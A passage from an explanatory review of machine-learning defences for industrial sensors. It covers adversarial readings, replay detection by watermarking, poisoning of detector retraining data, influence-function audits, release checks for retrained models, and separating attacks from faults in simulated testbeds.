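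The researchers' three networks diagnosed 89% to 91% of cases correctly on unaltered data. The researchers then altered the readings in six ways, ranging from random noise to methods that require full access to the network. They limited each change to a fraction of the sensor's standard deviation. At a limit of 0.15, for example, a temperature reading with a standard deviation of 2 degrees could change by up to 0.3 degrees. Accuracy without a defence fell to between 26% and 54% at that limit.

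The next table shows results for one of the networks with five defences and a combination that the researchers proposed. The first results column uses random noise of only 0.015 standard deviations, so it approximates normal operation. The other two show the mildest and the most damaging of the six attack types at 0.15 standard deviations.

| Defence | Almost unaltered | Mildest attack | Worst attack |
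|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 47% | 31% |
| Training on altered readings | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Rebuilding readings with an autoencoder | 75% | 75% | 66% |
| Rounding readings to 32 levels | 82% | 82% | 39% |
| Penalising sensitivity to small changes | 79% | 78% | 22% |
| Distillation (training a copy on softened answers) | 91% | 87% | 32% |
| Training on altered readings plus rounding | 86% | 81% | 48% |

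Training on altered readings gave the most consistent protection, but it lowered accuracy on clean data by about 13 percentage points. A plant would have this lower accuracy every day, even when no attack was under way. Distillation would have looked excellent in a test against only one or two kinds of attack. The combination kept most of the accuracy on clean data but still failed against one kind of attack.

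Random noise was the mildest attack on the undefended network, but it still cut accuracy from 90% to 47%. A sensor that has grown noisier with age could presumably cause a similar drop, so a fall in accuracy is poor evidence of an attack.

These defences try to keep the diagnosis correct, but they don't raise an alarm when it may be wrong. The researchers also allowed changes to all 52 sensors at once without requiring the altered readings to be consistent with the plant's physics. An invariant detector might therefore have caught some of them, but the benchmark didn't include one.

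*Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 follow-up in which Shaik and colleagues made networks mistake one Tennessee Eastman fault for another. Mustafa and colleagues trained on altered readings with SWaT data and report 95% accuracy in detecting attacks. However, they made the altered readings from the same attack recording that they later used for testing, so the test wasn't independent. Also, 88% of that recording is normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate.

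### Interference with a ventilator in a working factory

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues ran their experiment, published in the journal *Processes*, in a Greek synthetic-fibre factory. They had already trained four networks to recognise normal operation and three kinds of fault, and they tested them on a ventilator with a 7.5-kilowatt motor. The networks received four measures of vibration plus the motor's speed, temperature and current. During scheduled production stops, the researchers interfered with the equipment in five ways that imitate maintenance errors. The table shows the most frequent answers from the network they judged most robust.

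| Interference | Most frequent answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned vibration sensor | Normal | 50% |
| Loose motor foot | Cracked support | 67% |
| Badly fitting shaft | Normal | 69% |
| Loose bearing cap | Bearing fault | 61% |
| Weight added to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89% |

The researchers count all five rows as confusion, which seems too harsh. An impeller with a weight on it really is unbalanced, and a technician sent to look for a bearing fault would probably find the loose cap. The results for the shaft and the misaligned sensor are more worrying. The network mostly missed a real mechanical defect with the shaft, and another 36% of its outputs for the misaligned sensor were "cracked support" although the support was fine. The network had no "tampering" category, so it couldn't have classified any of the five cases that way.

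Adding categories for the five kinds of interference helped a great deal: the researchers kept most of the network, retrained its final stage on labelled examples and reached 96.5% accuracy. But the test contained the same five kinds of interference as the training data. They also recorded each kind in a separate period, so the classifier may have used differences in temperature or load to tell the periods apart. They acknowledge that they used only one ventilator and one training run per classifier, and that labelled examples of attacks are expensive to collect. A pump maker could record a misaligned sensor in the laboratory, but probably not every way a customer's pump might be disturbed.

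### One sensor or several

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested whether four detectors really used the physics of the process. They replaced readings recorded during attacks with false ones that concealed the attack. Three detectors became nearly useless:

| Detector | Readings it uses | Recall before | Lowest recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past patterns | One level sensor in SWaT | 63% | 6% |
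| Prediction plus cumulative sum | One pressure sensor in a simulated water network | 28% | 0% |
| Rules learned from data | 43 readings in a simulated water network | 47% | 0% |
| Classifier using two points in time | Three sensors in a SWaT simulator | 100% | 0% |

The classifier did much better overall than in the last column, with recall staying at 100% except under replay, in which the false readings are old genuine ones. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it to monitor a single sensor, all their false readings evaded it. They conclude that a detector needs to check both how sensors relate to each other and how readings change over time.

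Having many sensors isn't enough to detect tampering. An attacker who controlled four of the 43 readings cut the recall of the learned rules to about 1%. The classifier used only three sensors, but its recall was still 96% when old data replaced the readings from one of them, and 77% when it replaced those from two. An untouched sensor limits what an attacker can hide only if the detector compares it with the others. The process also limits how fast true readings can change. A tank can't drain in a second, so a reading that jumps when a deception begins or ends is suspicious.

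The attackers in these tests did not know the physics of the process or the alarm thresholds. Attackers with full access can do more damage. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, their largest changes reduced accuracy without a defence from about 90% to as little as 14%.

### Replay and the added signal

In a replay attack, the operator's screen and the detector receive old readings instead of live ones. Monday's tank readings, replayed on Tuesday, still have the right noise, obey the mass balance and are consistent with each other. The only difference from live data is that they don't respond to the controller's current actions.

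Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009 to exploit this by adding a small random signal to the control command and looking for it in the measurements. The method is called watermarking, although it has nothing to do with the watermarks in model weights. Here is an invented example in which the controller slightly varies the pump's flow, in litres a minute:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
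| Added change | +1 | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Live flow meter, deviation from 40 | +1.2 | −1.9 | +0.8 | +2.1 | −1.3 |
| Replayed flow meter, deviation from 40 | −0.9 | −1.2 | +2.1 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The test multiplies each deviation by the added change and sums the products. The sum is 11.3 for the live readings, close to the 11 that a perfect response would produce. It is 0.9 for the replayed readings, because they contain the response to Monday's signal. Five readings are too few for a reliable verdict, because chance could produce a sum of 4 or 5.

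Detectors often use the residual instead. The process model's prediction includes today's signal, while the replayed reading contains an old one. If the normal residual has variance Q and the response to the signal has variance W, the residual's variance under replay is Q + 2W. For normally distributed noise and a threshold that 0.5% of normal readings exceed, this gives:

| Size of response relative to noise | Chance of an alarm per reading | Average wait |
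|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2% | 45 readings |
| Equal | 11% | 10 readings |
| Three times as large | 52% | 2 readings |

The same threshold causes a false alarm every 200 readings on average, so a plant has to combine several readings before it stops a machine.

A stronger signal shortens the wait but disturbs the process more. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, trained a program to keep the signal weak in normal operation and strengthen it when replay seems likely. They measured the cost on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, as the deviation from the intended path during normal operation:

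| Goal or limit of the program | Path deviation (standard setting = 1) | Average wait for first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Save energy only | 0.06 | 34 readings |
| Low limit on the signal | 0.4 | 17 readings |
| Standard setting | 1 | 1 reading |
| High limit on the signal | 15 | 1 reading |
| Detect replay only | 99 | Immediate |

Going beyond the standard setting made the program much less accurate and almost no faster. The two longest waits are rough averages that varied widely between training runs. On a real stepper motor, the program detected a replay with full confidence within five readings.

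The motor is a sensible test of the electronics, since 3D printers use similar controllers. But the experiments didn't involve machining parts, so they don't show whether the added signal would push a part out of tolerance. Aftabi and colleagues say each process needs its own tuning. The method assumes the attacker can't predict the signal. A slipping belt or a stuck valve, not just an attack, could also cause a missing response.

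The computer can't vary the commands to a pump that always runs at one speed. At the camera station, it could change the lamp's brightness by about one per cent and check whether the pictures show the change. That might expose replayed pictures cheaply, but engineers would have to check that it doesn't interfere with detecting faint defects.

### How far to trust the testbed results

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) attributes SWaT's popularity to its realism and reproducibility, but warns that rankings of detectors can change with the metric, the tuning and the test procedure. Because researchers rely so heavily on a handful of recordings, they may well have tuned their methods to the peculiarities of SWaT's four attack days.

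The recordings are also effectively smaller than their row counts. SWaT's attack recording has 449,919 rows, of which 53,900 belong to attacks. Roughly two thirds of those attack rows come from a single attack on the filtration stage that lasted about ten hours, so a detector that catches only this attack has a recall of 67%.

A scoring rule called point adjustment makes matters much worse, because it counts every reading in an attack as detected if any one of them is flagged. For example, a detector could ignore the data and flag one reading in 1,000 at random. For simplicity, this example treats the other 35 attacks as equally long, at about 510 seconds each.

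| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.1% | 80% |
| Precision | 12% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.2% | 89% |

The random detector is almost certain to hit the ten-hour attack at least once, and it has a 40% chance of hitting each of the others. Its F1 of 89% would look respectable in a published table. Shi and colleagues therefore don't use the adjustment, and neither does *PhaseNet++* (2026), which also sets its threshold without using the attack labels.

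*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* takes the normal data for its SWaT test from the end of the seven normal days. This avoids the later change in the plant that made four of Shi and colleagues' detectors flag 80% of normal readings. A factory can't choose its normal days this way, so even a strict test like this one can leave out the hardest part of detection.

Some scoring conventions make detectors look worse than they are. Erba and Tippenhauer mention that SWaT was sometimes still in an abnormal state after an attack had ended. An alarm during this recovery counts as a false alarm, although an operator would probably want it.

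Attacks on WADI remain hard to detect. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports a precision of 90% and an F1 of 58% there, the second-best F1 in its comparison. These figures imply a recall of about 43%, so the method missed more than half of the attack samples.

The researchers who built the testbeds also staged the attacks, and many were meant to cause visible results such as an overflowing tank or a burst pipe. Someone who wants to spoil a product slowly would behave differently. Erba and Tippenhauer found that the public recordings underrepresent attacks that hide behind plausible readings, the kind a plant most needs a detector to catch. Attacks take up 12% of SWaT's attack recording, so a detector's precision would be much lower in a factory, where attacks are rare.

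## Experiments with poisoned training data and automatic retraining

Detectors go out of date because plants change, as the SWaT water treatment testbed did between its days of normal operation and its attack days. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent data, often automatically. Any tampered sensor readings in that data can then change what the detector treats as normal.

### How retraining can hide a manipulation

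Suppose the pump's detector raises an alarm when a bearing temperature is more than 3 standard deviations from the training average. The average was 60 degrees and the standard deviation was 1 degree. Someone then tampers with the sensor so that it reads 2 degrees too low for a month, and the maker retrains the detector on that month's data.

| Reported temperature | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
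|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 2 |
| 58 | 2 | 0 |
| 56 | 4 (alarm) | 2 |
| 61.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The false reading of 58 never raised an alarm, and after retraining the detector treats it as normal. A reading of 56, which the original detector would have flagged, now passes too. If somebody repairs the sensor, a genuine reading of 61.5 sets off the alarm, and staff may well blame the repair. Leaving readings that raised an alarm out of the training data doesn't help here, because 58 didn't raise one.

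Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that a retrained autoencoder withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. But Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, found that falsified retraining data could make an autoencoder miss all seven SWaT attacks they simulated. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, modelled only three or four sensors and actuators at a time, and did not use the testbed itself. Many of the poisoning attacks also required more falsified data than the original training set contained, which would give operators time to notice.

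Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

- Lowering the alarm threshold made many of the attacks fail. On SWaT, they could cut it to a quarter of its default value without causing false alarms.
- Making the detector examine longer stretches of data also helped, and reduced its F1 only from about 85% to 83%.
- Running two detectors side by side, one on short stretches and one on long ones, looks the most promising. On artificial signals, hiding a large attack from both took 62 falsified samples, about six times as much data as the training set. Hiding it from either one alone took at most eight.

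An alarm from a drift detector doesn't show whether the new data are safe to learn from. The speed of the change is a poor way to tell drift from poisoning in a factory, because the poisoning in the SWaT simulations was gradual and a replacement lamp causes sudden drift without any attack. Official guidance from 2025 nevertheless describes drift as gradual, unlike poisoning, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

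Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five continually updated models that classify network traffic from connected devices. The number of drift alarms did not rise or fall consistently with the amount of poisoning. With 0%, 40% and 100% of the labels wrong, one model produced 13, 13 and 10 alarms, and another produced 0, 15 and 10.

They also report that only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample in one experiment, and that none did when they changed labels. These figures are hard to interpret. In the first case, 40% of samples were poisoned, so about ten of the 24 alarms should have coincided with one by chance. In the second, every label was wrong, so every alarm should have coincided with a poisoned sample. The alarm totals are better evidence. A later section covers detectors that try to improve on these results by separating false drift from real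 drift.

### Wrong labels in steel inspection

The most relevant manufacturing experiment comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Finnish research centre VTT. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) describes how researchers corrupted the training data of a popular object detector, a network that draws a box around each defect and names its class. They altered either pictures from an industrial steel dataset or their labels, and looked for wrong severity grades, wrong sizes and missed defects.

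Wrong labels did far more damage than altered pictures. Changing the labels on less than 12% of the training data could make the model seriously misjudge the size and severity of defects, while altered pictures had little effect even when they made up more than half of a class. This is fairly good news for a plant, because a person can measure a defect again and correct its label, while a subtle change to a picture may be invisible. Permission to edit labels therefore deserves as much protection as permission to replace the model.

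Ordinary validation may miss the damage if its labels come from the poisoned data, and engineers often validate on a random part of the same data they train on. Suppose they set aside 1,000 pictures, of which 120 have wrong labels that follow a consistent pattern. A model that has fully learned the pattern would match every label and score 100%, while a model that grades every defect correctly would score 88%. The poisoned model would then look better, unless somebody had measured the defects independently.

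Tests of object detectors often count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. If the model's box covers only 6 millimetres of a 10-millimetre scratch, that share is 60% and the box counts as correct, so a plant that grades defects by size should compare the predicted and true sizes directly.

A test set dominated by one class can hide even more of the damage. One of the network-traffic models that Nwokoye and colleagues tested was 94.2% accurate both with clean training labels and with 40% of them wrong. Its precision suggests it gave the same answer every time.

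### Bad examples among the normal data

Many detectors learn only from normal data, so they have no defect labels to falsify. Bad examples can still enter the training data, for instance if someone exports the wrong hours from the plant's data archive. In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* reported tests of 11 detectors on SWaT data. The researchers either added attack readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data, or added noise to the same share of the normal readings. At 1%, that was about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of operation.

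| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 88% | 44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 88% | 66 |
| Angle-based detector | 87% | 67 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 87% | 30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85% | 65 |
| One-class support vector machine | 81% | 7 |
| Principal component analysis | 81% | 5 |
| Histograms | 77% | 1 |
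| Clusters | 75% | 18 |
| Isolation forest | 73% | 0 |
| Robust covariance | 73% | 13 |

The best detectors on clean data were among the worst on contaminated data. When 1% of randomly chosen attack readings were added to the training data, the F1 of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 85% to about 34%. This detector scores a reading by its distance from the fifth-closest training reading, so a few similar attack readings are enough to make an attack look normal. The F1 of principal component analysis, which summarizes how all the readings vary together, changed much less. Noise had little effect on any detector, but the researchers tested only one noise level.

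The experiment probably exaggerates the losses for detectors that compare single readings. The researchers divided one recording at random, so an attack reading in the training data could come from one second before an attack reading in the test data. A new attack would have no such close match in the training data. On the other hand, the researchers didn't design the contamination to defeat any particular detector. They cite 2009 work in which Rubinstein and colleagues used purpose-made poisoning to distort detectors based on principal component analysis, so that method's good result here doesn't show that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

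The researchers validated each detector on clean, labelled data that included attacks, and this check would have exposed the damage. Few plants have such data. Operators who validate only on normal readings might even choose the contaminated detector, because one that accepts more readings tends to raise fewer false alarms.

Camera detectors have the same weakness, but their performance usually drops less. In *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) mixed pictures of defective products into training sets that should show only good ones. With clean training data, a recent detector called Dinomaly scored a defective product higher than a good one 99.6% of the time. That rate fell to 95.2% with 10% contamination and 87.4% with 40%. The added pictures also appeared in the test, so these losses may be exaggerated too.

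Their remedy first compares small patches of each picture with a random tenth of all training patches, repeats this 100 times, and averages the distances to the closest match. Suppose a scratch appears in five patches. A random tenth contains none of them about 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the scratch often looks unusual. Normal steel appears in thousands of patches, so the sample nearly always contains a match. The method then trains a network on these scores and retrains it on the pictures that look normal. With this remedy, Dinomaly scored 99.2% at 40% contamination and lost only 0.3 points when the training data were clean.

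The method assumes that most of the pictures are good. If somebody dims the lamp for the whole retraining period, most of the pictures are manipulated, and the filter will keep them.

### Tracing bad behaviour to its training examples

If a retrained model behaves badly, engineers can ask which training examples are responsible. They could remove each example in turn and train again, but that would take thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a result Q that somebody wants to explain, such as a wrong verdict, the influence is

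I(z, Q) = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights. The last term, ∇ℓ(z, θ), is the gradient of the model's error on example z, which measures how strongly the example affects the weights in a training step. H contains the second derivatives of the average training error and measures how quickly that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. ∇Q(θ) measures how much the result changes when the weights change.

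In the simplest case, a model with one weight learns the average of five temperature rises (10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 degrees) and predicts 12. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 12 − 20 = −8, so its influence on the prediction is 8. Each example contributes a fifth of the average error, so the estimated change from removing the last one is −8/5 = −1.6 degrees. The actual change is −2, from 12 to 10. For large networks, H is far too big to invert exactly, and approximating its inverse adds further error.

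Engineers can also search for bad training examples before anything has gone wrong. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends ranking examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's error on that same example. In the temperature case, the size of this effect is 8² = 64 for the odd value and 2² = 4 for each of the others. A wrongly labelled picture tends to rank high because the model has to change more to fit it. On handwritten digits, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of wrong labels while flagging less than 1% of correct ones. Wrong labels were much harder to separate from correct ones on chest X-rays, and pictures of faint scratches are probably more like X-rays than digits.

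In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to networks that control machines by imitating an expert's demonstrations. They combined three scores. The first traces violations of safety limits instead of ordinary prediction errors, the second gives more weight to early steps in a run, and the third also accounts for how an error grows as the machine responds. In six simulated environments, they ranked the demonstrations and counted how many of 20 poisoned ones were in the top 30%.

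| Simulated task | Poisoned demonstrations found |
|---|---|
| Flying a drone | 20 of 20 |
| Running a chemical reactor | 16 of 20 |
| Heating and cooling a building | 15 of 20 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 14 of 20 |
| Controlling a pendulum | 13 of 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 12 of 20 |

Each task had 100 demonstrations, 20 of them poisoned, so removing 30 at random would remove six poisoned ones on average. Even for the spacecraft, the method removed 12, which is clearly better than chance. But it also discarded 18 good demonstrations and left eight poisoned ones among the remaining 70.

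The perfect result for the drone is less reliable than it looks. With 20% of demonstrations poisoned, the ranking score averaged 0.67 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These figures are consistent with two perfect runs and one that scored 0 because it ranked every poisoned demonstration below every good one. The chemical reactor experiment is closer to factory conditions, but its scores also varied widely.

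Good training examples can also have high influence scores. The only picture of a rare but real defect may have one, and deleting it would make the model worse. A person should therefore review the top of the list before anyone deletes anything.

### Checks before a retrained model goes live

A retrained model should have different weights, so neither a hash of the old model nor an integrity watermark can show whether the change is good. Operators need to check the data and the new model's behaviour instead. The evidence for the main checks is uneven:

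| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Frozen reference set | Experiments used clean test data to measure the damage, but did not test this as a release check |
| Held-back recent data | Common practice, but unreliable if the held-back labels are poisoned too |
| Label audit | Tests of ranking methods on pictures and simulated controllers |
| Record of where data came from | Recommendation only |
| Parallel run against the old model | Tests on data streams with drift and faults, but no attacks |
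| Rollback | The same tests, with mixed results; restoring the whole configuration is only a recommendation |

For the camera station, the frozen reference set would be pictures of independently measured needles. The plant never trains on them and keeps a signed copy. Both models classify the same pictures, so only their disagreements matter for the comparison. Suppose the new model misses eight defects that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new model would occur only about 2% of the time (10/512).

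A factory should compare each new model with the first approved one as well as its predecessor. If each monthly release misses one percentage point more defects than the last, every release will pass a two-point limit against the month before, but after a year the station will miss 12 points more. A legitimate change, such as a stricter customer limit, can also make a good model fail on the frozen test set. Somebody then has to make a deliberate, signed decision to update the set.

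Unlike the frozen pictures, recent pictures can show whether the model works on the new steel. But a random sample from the retraining period can include any data manipulated during that time, so the plant should measure some of these needles by hand. If the new model does well on the recent pictures but badly on the frozen ones, the plant should find out what changed before releasing the model.

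A label audit takes little effort compared with the damage that wrong labels did in the steel experiment. If 12% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 contains at least one wrong label 99.8% of the time. As with the defective reference parts, rarer errors require a much larger sample. Inspectors also make honest mistakes, so the plant needs to know its usual error rate. The auditors shouldn't see the original labels. Safarov and colleagues showed that ranking pictures by their method's scores greatly reduced how many an auditor had to inspect to find all the defective ones. Combining a ranked list with a random sample seems sensible, because an attacker may choose examples that rank low.

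The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with partners in four countries, recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of data changes. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and the operator should revalidate the system whenever new data enter the model. The record would help a plant find out who changed a label and when. The guidance also advises against storing suspicious data, which seems wrong for a factory because investigators may need those data to distinguish an attack from a fault. Keeping a locked copy outside the training set would be better.

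In a parallel run, the old model keeps making the decisions while the new one classifies the same needles. Staff then measure by hand any needles the two models classify differently. In a canary release, the new model first decides a small share of cases. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues tested a procedure with a two-stage canary release on 13 data streams. The procedure restored the old model if the new one did worse or the input data looked corrupted.

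When each retraining counted as no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage, and with it the rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, the rollbacks happened as planned, but simply retraining still gave a better result. When each retraining counted for more, the full procedure beat retraining at every drift alarm, retraining at fixed intervals and never retraining on four streams.

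These results are weak evidence against using rollback in a factory. The scoring counted all wrong predictions equally, but a defective injector needle that reaches a customer costs far more than a good one wrongly rejected. The corruption was also a simulated fault rather than an attack. However, compared with retraining at every drift alarm, the full procedure retrained only an eighth to a third as often before any real drift had begun, which should give bad data fewer chances to enter the model.

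Rolling back only the weights may not restore the old behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends also restoring the data transformations the model depends on. At the camera station, this means restoring the image preparation, and it makes sense to restore the threshold and acceptance rules too. The plant also needs to keep several old versions, because the most recent one may already have been trained on manipulated data.

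After a rollback, automatic retraining has to pause, or the next model will learn from the same bad data. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a procedure that blocks retraining after corruption until the data look normal again or a time limit expires. If somebody is still manipulating the sensor when the time limit expires, retraining could resume on bad data, so a plant may prefer to have a person check the sensor first.

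## Simulations that separate attack from wear and changed conditions

Someone checking a suspicious sensor needs to tell tampering from a worn part or the effects of a hot day, but few plants have a method for this. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou interviewed 19 people, including testbed researchers, security experts, and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen either had not adopted a method for telling attacks from faults or knew of none that worked well. The paper also shows pressure readings from the WADI water testbed during a staged leak and a similar fault, which a statistical detector can't tell apart.

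Most research on the problem uses simulations, because the researchers then know the cause of every deviation. A factory rarely does.

### Clues to the cause

Several of the clues involve a gateway, a device that collects readings from a group of sensors and passes them to the plant network.

| Clue | Suggests | Reason | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deviation follows temperature or dust | Changed conditions | Heat and dirt affect instruments, while false values have no need to follow the weather | A loose contact that opens when it gets hot |
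| One sensor deviates and its neighbours don't | Fault | Sensors usually wear out one at a time | Tampering with a single device |
| All sensors behind one gateway deviate together | Attack | Whoever controls the gateway can alter everything that passes through it | A failing gateway or power supply |
| The noise repeats exactly | Replay | Real noise practically never repeats | Faulty software that resends old data |
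| The change starts just after logged work | Maintenance error or legitimate change | A new lamp or a moved camera changes the readings at once | Tampering during the visit |
| An independent measurement disagrees | False reading | The process hasn't changed, only the reported value | A broken sensor |

An independent measurement shows whether the machine or the reading is wrong, but it can't distinguish a broken sensor from an altered reading.

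Cause and effect between devices can also help distinguish attacks from faults. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a tank with a motorized inlet valve and a flow meter. A valve failure changes the flow reading, but a flow meter failure doesn't affect the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look believable therefore has to falsify the valve's position as well, and a single fault is less likely to make both readings wrong.

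How fast a deviation develops is a much weaker clue. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults are abrupt and short, while attackers stay longer to do more damage. That fits a broken wire but not a bearing that wears out over a year. The oilfield simulation described below is set up almost the opposite way, with slow drift among the faults and abrupt changes among the attacks.

Software logs can sometimes show whether an attack or a fault caused a problem. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly automate a comparison of logs and measurements that analysts in the energy industry make by hand. Their method covers software that manages solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. It finds the program variable that holds the measurement in the incident report, then traces where the value came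 from and which commands it influenced. It compares events along that path with patterns typical of particular causes. At the camera station, a similar search might trace a wrong verdict to a changed tolerance.

Ahsan and colleagues tried this on five cases, including false data, ordinary faults, memory corruption and a situation where the method can give the wrong answer. The results show that the idea can work, but five cases are too few to show how often it fails. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) proposes using the behaviour of the whole control loop instead, without an added signal or encryption.

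### How clues combine

A clue is useful only to the extent that it is more common with one cause than with another. In an invented example, faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks, and all the sensors behind one gateway change in the same minute in 40% of attacks and 2% of faults. Such a change is 20 times as common in attacks, so observing it lowers the odds in favour of a fault from 1,000:1 to 50:1.

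The maintenance log shows no work that day. If that is true of nearly all attacks and half of all faults, the odds in favor of a fault drop to about 25 to 1. The probability of an attack is then about 4%, so a fault is still much more likely. But suppose the noise also repeats exactly, which happens in 10% of attacks and 0.01% of faults. That shifts the odds toward an attack by a factor of 1,000, making an attack 40 times as likely as a fault.

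As with combined detectors, this calculation works only if the clues are independent. A failing gateway could change all its readings at once and also resend old data, so the two clues together would be weaker evidence of an attack than the calculation implies.

### A simulated oilfield

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, September 2026) is the most detailed test of these clues. It simulates three sites, each with four wells that feed a shared pipe. At each site, 15 instruments measure pressure, temperature and flow at every well and in the shared pipe. Three gateways collect the readings. The study used no field data, so all its results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

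Each simulated episode lasted three days, with a reading every ten minutes. All the episodes included weather and normal operating changes, such as valve adjustments and short shutdowns. In 70% of them, one of three causes also began to distort the readings partway through and continued to the end.

| Cause | Simulated forms | Sensors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Drift, stuck value, sudden step, wrong scale, bursts of noise | One in 85% of cases, otherwise two |
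| Environment | Heat, dust or both | Two to eight |
| Attack | Constant or growing bias, wrong scale, replay, false values that preserve the mass balance | Two or more behind one gateway in 70% of cases, otherwise one device |

The researchers deliberately made some faults and attacks alike. They drew the sizes of both from the same range, and a single drifting sensor is statistically much like a single sensor whose readings an attacker gradually falsifies. The two-distribution bound implies that no classifier can reliably tell such cases apart, so the error rates partly reflect how many of them the researchers chose to include.

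The system compares the readings with a digital twin, a running model of a plant that predicts what its sensors should read. The twin consists of 12 physical relations. One requires the flows from the four wells to add up to the flow in the shared pipe. Four others each relate one well's pressure drop to the square of its flow.

For example, suppose the true flows are 30, 25, 20 and 25, but the meter at the second well reads 33. The wells then seem to deliver 108 while the shared pipe carries 100. The second well's pressure drop also fits a flow of 25, whereas a flow of 33 would need a drop about 74% higher. Both relations fail, and a fault in the second well's meter is the only single-instrument fault that would explain both failures.

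Every hour, a classifier made of many small decision trees examines the previous six hours of data. Its inputs include the residuals, their correlation with temperature and dust, the number of deviating sensors behind each gateway, and the similarity between current and earlier noise. It outputs a probability for each of four conditions: normal, fault, environment and attack. The system raises an alarm when the probability that something is wrong exceeds a threshold twice in a row. The researchers used data from normal operation to set the threshold, allowing one false alarm every 20 days. In the test at the main site, false alarms occurred about once every 37 days.

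### Fast detection, slower attribution

The system detected attacks much sooner than it could identify them. These are the results for the main site:

| Cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Environment | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

When the alarm went off, the classifier attributed 58% of attacks to a fault or the weather. It had processed only two suspicious windows by then, and Aljumaily and colleagues explain that the early evidence of an attack resembles a fault. Results were similar at the other two sites, where 35% to 45% of attacks were correctly identified at the alarm.

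When the researchers cut the deviations to a quarter of their usual size, the system still detected at least 96% of attacks. But this reduction didn't affect replay attacks, and the false values that preserved the mass balance were still large, so the 100% detection rate doesn't mean the system would catch a careful attacker.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the four conditions, was 82%. F1 was 97% for normal operation, 82% for attacks, 81% for environment and 67% for faults. These figures cover windows in which the deviation clearly exceeded the instruments' noise. Including the less obvious windows lowered macro-F1 to 72%.

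Accuracy also varied greatly between forms of the same cause. The classifier correctly attributed every window with a stuck sensor and 95% of those with replay, but only 48% of those with a drifting sensor. The low accuracy on drift is a problem for factories, because ageing instruments often drift slowly.

### What each clue contributed

The researchers then removed groups of inputs to see how much each group mattered. They had also built a second twin, which learned from data to predict each sensor's readings from those of the others.

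| Inputs | Macro-F1, average of three sites |
|---|---|
| All | 82% |
| Without the data-driven twin | 82% |
| Without the replay check | 81% |
| Without the gateway and neighbour comparison | 81% |
| Without correlation with weather | 80% |
| Without noise level and stuck-value checks | 80% |
| Data-driven twin only | 77% |
| No twin, raw readings only | 58% |

The physical relations supplied most of the useful information. The gateway comparison added less than one percentage point, even though most of the simulated attacks affected several sensors behind one gateway. The classifier could probably get much of the information in that comparison from the individual residuals.

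Removing the replay check lowered macro-F1 by about one point overall but raised the share of replay attacks correctly identified at the alarm from 38% to 53%. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that the check works only once replayed data fill most of the six-hour window, though they didn't test this explanation.

The simulation also gives the physical twin an advantage, because the twin's equations have the same form as those that generated the data. A real pump or well won't follow them as closely. Shi and colleagues found that the detector with explicit process models wasn't consistently the best on real testbed recordings.

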